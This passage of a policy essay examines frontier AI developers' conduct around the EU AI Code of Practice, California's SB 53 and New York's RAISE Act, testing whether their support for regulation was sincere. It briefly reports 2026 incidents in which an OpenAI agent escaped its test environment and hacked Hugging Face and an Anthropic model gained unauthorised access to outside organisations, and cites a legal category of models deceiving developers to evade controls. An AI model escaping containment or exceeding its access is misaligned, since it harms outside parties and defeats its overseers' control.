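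The companies said the drafters had gone beyond the law and were asking for things that would expose trade secrets or slow releases without making anyone safer. The chairs said the text came out of several rounds of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and involved difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints". Those constraints could also explain some of the cuts, because a code meant to show compliance with the Act is poorly suited to adding whistleblower rights that the Act does not contain.

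So the narrowing is not proof that lobbying worked. The lobbying failed on its main point, because the final Code still requires independent evaluators to test new frontier models before release. Amazon and Google then signed the Code even though it contained a duty their trade association had opposed. Their signatures are better evidence of a real concession than they would be if the companies had drafted the duty themselves.

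The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had already endorsed a softer version of outside testing. It wrote that third-party assessments can complement internal safety processes but cannot replace them. The Code is consistent with this view, since it adds outside tests to internal ones. The disagreement was over whether developers should have to arrange such tests and on whose terms.

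### Attempts to delay or simplify the Act

Some companies tried to postpone the underlying law while preparing to accept the Code. In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, signed a letter asking the Commission for a two-year pause covering both high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models. A week later, Mistral announced that it would sign the Code. In June, CCIA Europe had also called for a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI did not sign the July letter, but this is weak evidence of their views because the letter came from European companies.

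Mistral's conduct illustrates why a signature alone shows little. The pause would have delayed its duties by two years. Because the pause did not happen, the Code was a convenient way to meet them.

The Commission refused to pause the general-purpose rules, but in November 2025 it proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes meant to simplify EU technology law. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the resulting changes postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems (AI tools for sensitive uses such as hiring) to December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028. The changes did not postpone the duty to evaluate frontier models, which the Commission began to enforce on 2 August 2026, as planned.

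The delay campaign therefore succeeded for users and makers of high-risk systems but not for frontier developers. Most of the companies in the July letter were not frontier developers. If the pause had covered general-purpose models, the Code would have remained a set of voluntary promises for two years, with no enforceable duty behind them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not compel anyone. EUbusiness reported that it would instead work closely with providers, in particular those who followed the Code. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion.

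The AI Office has few people to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. A small team can read reports and ask questions, but would struggle to repeat many of the companies' tests.

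The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. According to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, quoted in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how much access developers gave to external evaluators and what they did with outside safety recommendations. These are the right questions, because a company can satisfy the Code on paper with an evaluator who had too little access to find anything.

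Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said some providers had received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. Cooperation can therefore spare a company some formal scrutiny, which is a commercial reason to sign the Code unrelated to future laws.

Signing the Code has not spared OpenAI and Anthropic from scrutiny by the Commission. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) followed on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report,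 the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied to the incidents.

The Code leaves less room for that argument. Its signatories promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to report a serious cyberattack within five days. Accounts differ on what OpenAI did. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both can be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post.

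According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three nonprofits, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to use its full powers, up to removing models from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves.

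By 6 December 2026, the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that formal investigations could open that month. Before enforcement began, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had argued that the office's first months would decide whether providers treated the Code as a serious framework or a "voluntary gesture". A thorough investigation of two prominent signatories would make them more likely to take it seriously.

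### Whether refusing was a realistic option

Meta stayed in the European market after refusing to sign the Code, so signing was a choice. But the choice was only about how to comply, because Meta must still satisfy Article 55 in its own way, without the Code's legal certainty. The Commission warned in its guidelines that companies outside the Code could expect more requests for information. Under the Act, the Commission must also take commitments made under a code into account when it sets a fine.

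A rough calculation shows why most companies would sign the Code whatever they thought of regulation. If following the Code costs c, a company's own method costs a, and there is a chance r that the Commission rejects that method and causes a further loss F, then signing is cheaper when c is less than a + rF, or when r is above (c − a)/F. In an invented case where the Code costs 10, the company's own method costs 6 and a rejection costs 50, the company should sign if it thinks the chance of rejection is above 8%.

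This calculation does not include the chance of a stricter law, which was central to the forestalling model. A company would sign on these terms whether or not it wanted to prevent future rules. If an observer is initially 50% confident that a company is not forestalling, and thinks a non-forestaller would sign with a probability of 0.9 and a forestaller with a probability of 0.8, a signature raises that confidence to only about 53%.

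Some companies also had more reason to refuse than others. Meta had built its AI strategy on models that anyone could download, and a company cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copies. The Code's duty to withdraw a model when necessary was therefore harder for Meta to fulfil than for Anthropic or OpenAI, which run their main models on servers they control. Part of the difference between Meta and the signatories may come from their products rather than their attitudes to safety.

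### The five tests

The Code required more than many companies were already doing. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* pointed out that several developers had published no safety framework and that many published model descriptions omitted safety evaluations. The change was smaller for OpenAI, which says it had worked with outside testers since launching GPT-4 in 2023. But choosing its own testers is less demanding than having to give a regulator an explanation whenever it uses none. The Code more clearly goes beyond existing practice than a law that only requires companies to publish what they already do.

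Stricter options were available, including the third draft. The Act also let the Commission write binding common rules if no adequate code was ready by August 2025, so companies had a reason to prefer a code they could influence. Amazon, Google and Meta belonged to an association that opposed compulsory outside assessments, which counts against the view that Amazon and Google sincerely supported that duty. OpenAI and Anthropic were not members, and signing counts modestly in their favour, though neither had to choose publicly between the third draft and the final text.

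The Code does not prevent stricter rules. Following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, and its state-of-the-art standard is meant to tighten over time. The Act is closer to a ceiling because it limits the power of EU member states to add their own restrictions on AI, but it did so before any company signed the Code. A company can still try to use the Code as a ceiling elsewhere, as OpenAI did in August 2025 when it asked California to treat signatories as compliant with state rules.

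The duties take a lot of staff time and can delay a release, but Article 55 already imposed much of that burden. Signing adds only the difference in burden between following the Code and complying in the company's own way, which may be small or even negative. That is much less than the burden a company takes on by helping to pass a law that would otherwise fail.

Europe offers little evidence on whether developers later supported stronger rules, because no stricter law on frontier models was close to passing there after the Code appeared. The main public fight was over delay. Developers faced harder choices in the American states, because legislators there were still deciding whether to have a law at all and companies could back the stricter or the weaker bill.

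## California's SB 53 and Anthropic's endorsement

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill also by State Senator Scott Wiener, and asked a group of experts what the state should do instead. In a June 2025 report, they recommended "trust but verify", and Wiener revised SB 53 to follow that approach. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta took no official position.

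### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of these large developers to publish and follow a safety framework on ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages risks from models it uses internally.

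A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment when it releases a new frontier model. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts about a model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

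The law does not require outside testing. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties and report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing each model, but it can comply by reporting no involvement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, explained that developers had to disclose "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, and that the bill set no particular standards. The EU Code, by contrast, requires outside evaluation of most new flagship models.

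SB 53 is therefore a transparency mandate that also makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own framework. The developer may still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

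The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in less than an hour. Lawsuits may worry developers more. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that published safety policies could help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. SB 53 does not itself make developers liable for harm their models cause. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported that Wiener advertised this difference from SB 1047 when he announced his summer amendments.

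### What the bill lost before the endorsement

The bill was stronger in July. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported on 16 July that the Assembly's privacy committee had added a requirement for third-party audits, which would have checked large developers' compliance with the law starting in 2030.

Legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 at least six days before Anthropic endorsed the bill, and probably ten. In early September, Transformer reported that they had removed the audits the week before and had amended the bill "last Friday", 29 August. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025), dated the same day, records decisions on a long list of Senate bills, many of which the committee passed with amendments. A legislative analysis of the 2 September version, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes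 no audit requirement.

Legislators made a second round of cuts between 2 and 5 September. The table lists the main changes from both rounds.

| Provision | July version | Final law | When it changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third-party audits | Required from 2030 | None | By 2 September, probably on 29 August |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million | By 2 September |
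| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | By 5 September |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | 2–5 September |
| Assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state | By 5 September |
| Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covers | Yes | None; the Department of Technology advises the legislature | 2–5 September |

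A large developer writes its own framework, so the state needs a way to find out whether the developer is following it. Auditors would have checked directly. Without them, Transformer argued, discovery would depend almost entirely on an insider choosing to speak up. Days later, legislators removed the law's protection for insiders who are outside testers, auditors, or other contractors, although a tester may be the first person to notice that a company has ignored its own rules.

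According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 protects employees in safety roles who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's disclosure rules, before anyone gets hurt. An engineer outside the safety team has no protection under SB 53 for the same report. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* overstates the law's limits by reporting that it generally protects employees only after harm has occurred.

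Keeping reports on internal use confidential is easier to defend. A company may use its most capable model internally for months before release, and a public description of the model's weaknesses could help an attacker or a competitor. The state still receives a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. But outside researchers cannot check these summaries, and the law gives the state no power to test the models itself.

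The September amendments also added some duties. Large developers must review their frameworks every year, and smaller frontier developers, which previously had no transparency duties, must publish the basic facts about their models.

### Who asked for the changes

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", without naming any companies. At the committee's hearing on 11 September, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said he had worked with stakeholders and the governor's administration. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the last amendments came from negotiations with both.

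The whistleblower change has the clearest history. Sunny Gandhi, also of Encode, told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies, which he did not name, had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He partly accepted their argument, saying that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against their employers. At least one of the bill's sponsors therefore saw the change as a reasonable compromise.

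The evidence shows who benefited from the other cuts but not who requested them. Bloomberg Law reported that the committee had added the audits over the technology industry's objections. Three trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the committee in September that even a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also called quarterly summaries of internal use unnecessary. The associations wanted weaker provisions, but it is unclear whether they proposed the new penalty or the confidential channel.

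Wiener told San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and a spokesperson later declined to name the people and organisations involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but withheld any direct correspondence with Wiener's office, as the law allows. The newspaper established that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Anthropic therefore helped with the bill before endorsing it, but "technical assistance" could mean trying to strengthen the bill, trying to weaken it, or simply advising on definitions.

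### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on the same day that the Assembly sent the amended bill back to committee (California Senate, *Senate Daily Summary*, 2025). The amendments of 5 September were already in print, so the company knew what it was endorsing.

Anthropic wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It mentioned its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the detailed reports it publishes with its models. In a letter quoted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the bill's sponsors called the requirements "minimal" compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily. Incident reports and summaries of internal use were new legal duties, but most of the law required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing. By the first of the five tests, the endorsement is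 weak evidence about its motives.

Anthropic gave a reason why a company might want a law that requires what it already does. It argued that without SB 53, developers of increasingly powerful models might have growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose two developers earn 10 each if both keep publishing careful risk assessments. If one stops and releases its models sooner, it earns 12 and the other earns 7. If both stop, they earn 8 each. Each developer earns more by stopping, whatever the other does, so both stop and earn 8 instead of 10. A law requiring the assessments can prevent this if the expected penalty for breaking it is more than 2. Both developers would then have a selfish reason to support the law, even if they neither expected a stricter bill nor wanted to prevent one.

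The argument is sound in principle, but SB 53 supports it only partly. The expected cost of a violation is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, plus any damage from lawsuits and bad publicity. The September amendments cut the maximum fine by 90%, and removing the audits probably made detection less likely. A developer can also lower its standards legally by rewriting its framework and publishing an explanation. The law does make it harder to lower standards in secret, which has some value because customers, journalists and competitors can react.

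Anthropic asked for three future improvements. It warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and thought regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

The second request set Anthropic apart from the trade associations, which had just thanked Wiener for reducing the detail that frameworks must contain. The third was for a kind of power that had partly been in the bill a few days earlier, when the Attorney General could still change which developers the bill covered. Anthropic did not mention that legislators had just removed this power or that they had removed the audits, and it did not ask for audits to be added later. In its letter to the legislature, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted it, Anthropic said only that no major bill was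 perfect and did not list the three requests.

Anthropic also praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, which suggests that it liked at least part of the lighter approach and was not just accepting the best bill available. The law also limits stricter rules in two ways. It bars California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models, and it gives no agency the power to tighten the main duties. The second limit matters more, because every adjustment to those duties now needs a new bill. The ban on local rules matters less than it did for tobacco, since cities were never the most likely source of strict AI rules. Even so, the legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that it might need further legislation on smaller developers and on models behind the frontier.

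### OpenAI's letter and the silence of Google and Meta

On 11 August, while the bill still contained the audit requirement, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom. According to Transformer, he asked the state to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

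OpenAI presented this as harmonisation, which is a reasonable argument, since duplicate paperwork can waste time without making anyone safer. The EU Code's testing duties are heavier than SB 53's, so Transformer was not quite right to describe the alternatives as looser than California's rules. But the Code does not make companies publish their frameworks in full, and Californians could not rely on European officials to protect a whistleblower in San Francisco. The federal option was much weaker, because Lehane's request did not say what an agreement with a federal agency had to contain, and a company and an agency could presumably agree on very little.

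OpenAI had signed the Code, so the proposal could have exempted it from California's requirements without any new commitment. The policy researcher Miles Brundage called OpenAI's position "very disingenuous" because the company had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected its real aim was to reduce the number of bills. OpenAI could have wanted both fewer bills and a single good standard, but in the letter it did ask for a way around state rules when no federal law existed to replace them.

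The final law contains a much narrower version of the idea. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. EU rules do not qualify, and the exemption does not cover safety frameworks or risk summaries. If this clause was a response to OpenAI, Wiener made only a very small concession.

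OpenAI, Google and Meta are not listed as supporters or opponents in the committee's record of registered positions. At the September hearing Diane Dixon, a Republican member, asked why the large platforms had taken no position, and Wiener replied that he could not speak for them. But CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, joined TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce in opposing the bill unless legislators amended it further. The Chamber of Progress, another technology association, opposed it outright.

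The three associations made at least one strong argument in their joint letter. They objected to exempting companies below the revenue threshold from the main duties, because a small company could build a dangerous model, and they quoted Newsom's own experts in support. But they also asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. A group worried mainly about catastrophic risks from small developers would have little reason to ask for gentler enforcement against large ones.

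In August 2025, Meta launched a political fund in California. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed another, Leading the Future. Transformer said both were meant to discourage AI regulation. It also reported that technology companies were still pushing back against SB 53 in private, mostly in Wiener's office, so a company's official silence doesn't show that it had accepted the bill. Anthropic took a clearer position than its main competitors and sent a lobbyist to the hearing to state it.

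### Amodei's account of the negotiations

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a post answering critics who said the company had supported a watered-down law. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, published a full translation. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had sought the strongest bill it could get and had earlier prepared a stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to SB 53. He said Wiener eventually had to compromise to get at least one other large AI company to be at least neutral. He added that Anthropic had made clear at the time that SB 53 was only a beginning.

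The 2025 endorsement confirms his last point, since it listed improvements and described the bill as a foundation to build on. The claim about neutrality also fits the public record fairly well. Legislators weakened the bill in response to opponents, and three of the largest developers then took no official position. Amodei may have had OpenAI in mind, because it had lobbied Newsom in August, but neither Wiener nor Encode named any company at the hearing.

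The same facts also fit a different explanation, that Wiener most needed to satisfy Newsom in 2025. The legislature had passed SB 1047 despite fierce industry opposition, and the bill failed only because Newsom vetoed it. Wiener and Billen both said that the governor's administration had taken part in the negotiations. The two explanations could both be true if Newsom was unwilling to sign a bill that every other large developer opposed. But if his own objections were the obstacle, another company's neutrality may have mattered less than Amodei suggested.

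Nobody at the hearing mentioned a stronger Anthropic draft. Wiener's spokesman acknowledged "technical assistance", which could include such a draft, but his office would not describe how the late amendments came about. Amodei's account of the draft therefore rests on his own word. Anthropic could settle much of the question by publishing the dated draft. If it required an earlier audit or set a larger penalty than the July bill, that would be good evidence that the company had wanted more than it later endorsed.

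The draft matters a lot for judging Anthropic's motives. Using the invented likelihoods from the first section and assuming the two choices are independent, an observer who starts at 50% should end up as follows.

| What Anthropic did | Calculation | Belief that it was not forestalling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backed SB 53 but no stricter version | (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9) | 37% |
| Backed SB 53 and a stricter version | (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) | 89% |

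These numbers exaggerate the difference in two ways. A company risks less by supporting a bill privately than publicly, so a secret draft should count for less than an open campaign for the July bill. Newsom might also have vetoed the July bill anyway, in which case Anthropic's failure to campaign for it is weak evidence about the company. Still, the public record alone is closer to the first row, because Anthropic formally endorsed the bill only after it was weakened and did not object to the loss of the audits.

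Amodei also said that SB 53 had allowed Anthropic to push for stronger bills in other states, including Massachusetts, and that the company had helped pass a stronger law in Illinois. Anthropic's conduct there is easier to check than the history of an unpublished draft.

### The first year

The bill passed its final Senate vote 29 to 8, according to the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) for 12 and 13 September, and most of its duties began in January 2026. The state's first official figures are due from 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin reporting annually on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must begin reporting on whistleblowers. The information in both reports will be combined and anonymized, so readers will not learn which companies were involved. Until the reports appear, the public can read the developers' frameworks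 but has few ways to tell whether the developers are following them.

California also has few people to check whether developers comply. Before the bill passed, the state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need about $2 million a year and eight staff, a small team even compared with the EU's. It said it could not cover the cost without new funding. The estimate included reviewing incident reports, a job that legislators later gave to the Office of Emergency Services.

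*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November 2026, described how California should put SB 53 into practice. It listed basic choices the state still had to make, such as how detailed a safety framework must be, which companies the rules should cover and how officials should sort through incident reports. So a year after the law passed, neither a developer nor a critic who wanted to accuse it of publishing too little could be sure how much detail would satisfy the state.

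Ziosi and colleagues argued that SB 53 helps with a dilemma lawmakers face. They may entrench bad rules if they act too early, but may act too late if they wait for proof of danger. A disclosure law produces evidence in the meantime. SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Ziosi and colleagues did not present the law as sufficient, and said that California also needed stronger outside evaluation, better information about serious incidents, and preparation for AI systems that might fully automate AI research.

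The report's description of the law is sometimes generous. It says the approach lets government bodies verify what companies claim about risks, but under SB 53 officials mostly receive documents the companies wrote. Several contributors have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led Newsom's expert group, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services. These moves do not discredit the report, whose criticisms are sensible, but they are a reason to check its favourable judgements against the text of the law.

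The OpenAI and Anthropic hacking incidents of summer 2026 illustrate the gap in reporting. A legislature would want to know about such events before writing a stricter law. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion, so on a plain reading of SB 53, the companies had to report the incidents only if a model had deceived its developer to get around controls and thereby materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU Code makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable in its own right.

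By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on which models and developers the law should cover. It is not required to review the definition of an incident, the size of the fines or the lack of an audit requirement. Legislators would have to take up any changes to these themselves, and Wiener, who was by then running for Congress, said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update the law.

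## New York's RAISE Act and its rewriting to match California

In June 2025, three months before California's SB 53 became law, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on the bill until December, when she proposed replacing all of it with the text of California's law. The episode is a fairly direct test of whether a mild law in one state weakens a stricter bill in another.

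### What the legislature passed

The June bill, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. The ban also covered using a model inside the company, except to develop or test it.

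The developer would have made the first judgment about whether the risk was unreasonable, and no official would have had to approve a release. But the attorney general could have sued for up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and also asked for a court order. New York's courts could therefore have blocked releases, which is the heaviest kind of restriction and one that SB 53 lacks. Developers would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

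The bill the legislature passed had no audit requirement or whistleblower protections, although the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists both among the things the governor's amendments removed. According to the think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the first version required third-party evaluation and met fierce opposition. Legislators must have dropped that requirement by June, before California had a law to copy, so SB 53 does not explain its removal.

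### The governor's rewrite

New York's governor can propose edits to a bill and sign it on the understanding that legislators will make the changes the following year. Hochul sent her edits on 9 December 2025. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, reported that the edits replaced the whole bill with SB 53, almost word for word.

The two sides reached a deal and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the original lacked "adequate specificity". The legislature then passed the agreed amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026.

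| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Third-party audits | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Incidents that developers must report | Several kinds that show an increased risk | Mostly those that have already caused harm | Mostly those that have already caused harm |
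| Companies with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on training | Those with revenue above $500 million | Those with revenue above $500 million |

Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and some firmer wording. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) noted that a company's safety plan must describe "in detail" how it handles risks, whereas California requires it to describe only its approach. New York Law Journal (2025) reported strong but unsuccessful efforts to get the 15-day deadline.

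The faster deadline does less because the final law applies it to fewer incidents than the June bill did. Under that bill, a developer would have had to report a theft of model weights, a critical failure of its safety controls or a model acting without a user's request, if the event clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final law, in the text published by the New York State Senate, uses SB 53's narrower definition, which usually requires actual harm.

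The hacking incidents of summer 2026 would have been much easier to bring under the June bill than under the final version. The rewrite also delayed the law's start from March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it, to 1 January 2027.

Some of the language copied from California made New York's law stricter. It added a requirement for quarterly summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, and lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. New York's law is weaker than California's in one respect, because it has no special protection for whistleblowers.

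The change in coverage matters most for young companies. A start-up could spend billions on training a model before its revenue reached $500 million, and would have been exempt from the main duties until then. Hochul also dropped a clause on distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. One of Lapowsky's sources said this "let China off the hook", since the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reportedly used the technique. But the June bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a company that had distilled a model cheaply might have been exempt anyway.

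### A regulator that can ask for more

New York's biggest addition to the California model is an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider further reporting and publication requirements. No California agency has this power under SB 53. San Francisco Public Press called the two laws nearly indistinguishable in their regulatory effect. That is fair for most of companies' initial duties, but New York could add to them.

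Large developers must register with the office, disclose their main owners and pay a proportionate share of its costs. The fees are sensible because California's Department of Justice had said it could not afford to enforce SB 53 without new money. The penalty for not registering is only $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees.

The office is still small. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that the first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, as deputy director. Hochul said the state could also look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI. The office could recommend one in its annual reports, which begin in 2028, but it can add requirements only about information, so making a kill switch compulsory would probably need a new law.

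The attorney general enforces most of the law. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), she announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, a week after the new office had opened registration, and was still hiring staff for the unit.

### Who asked for California's wording

The clearest public request to match California came from Tech:NYC, a trade group for New York's technology industry. Its president, Julie Samuels, told City & State that doing so would create "a national standard, which is what the country needs" (*Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, 2025). Leading the Future, a political fund that was also attacking Bores's campaign for Congress, made a similar complaint about a patchwork of state rules.

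Other opponents wanted to weaken or stop the bill. Lapowsky reported that a network backed by Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. According to *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, an article in *The Verge*, a group of technology companies and universities paid for advertisements against the bill that may have reached more than two million people.

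Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had wanted and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. If so, the governor did not just adopt the trade group's edits. She may have found it easier to defend a text that another Democratic governor had already signed than to choose among competing drafts.

Campaign money doesn't settle the question either. Dayen, a journalist at *The American Prospect*, reported that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. But Bores also held one, which raised $250,000. One person who had seen the governor's edits guessed that Leading the Future had scared her. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on government decisions.

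### What the developers supported

The Future of Life Institute's review of company positions lists neither Anthropic nor OpenAI as supporting or opposing the original bill. It found that Meta had opposed the bill through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and CCIA, and that an industry group with ties to Google had called it too broad and warned that it could conflict with federal policy.

After Hochul signed the act, OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support and, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, welcomed having similar laws in two large states. OpenAI's Chris Lehane still preferred a single federal standard but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction". Tech:NYC (2025) also welcomed the alignment between the two states' laws. Google and Meta do not appear to have endorsed the amended law in their own names.

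These statements support the amended law, not the bill the legislature passed. OpenAI and Anthropic praised its similarity to California's law, which came from Hochul's changes. They spoke after she and the legislators had settled the terms, so their support did not help the law pass, and they gave up almost nothing by offering it. The law also required little that was new. According to its findings, the major developers had already made published safety frameworks an industry best practice.

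Anthropic's and OpenAI's silence on the June bill is better evidence than their later praise. The bill was stricter and had passed both chambers, but neither company publicly asked Hochul to sign it. This counts modestly against both, because a company that sincerely wanted regulation could still have worried about how a court would interpret "unreasonable risk". It counts somewhat more against Anthropic, which claims to seek the strongest bill it can get, than against OpenAI, which had asked for fewer separate state rules all along.

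### Did SB 53 act as a ceiling?

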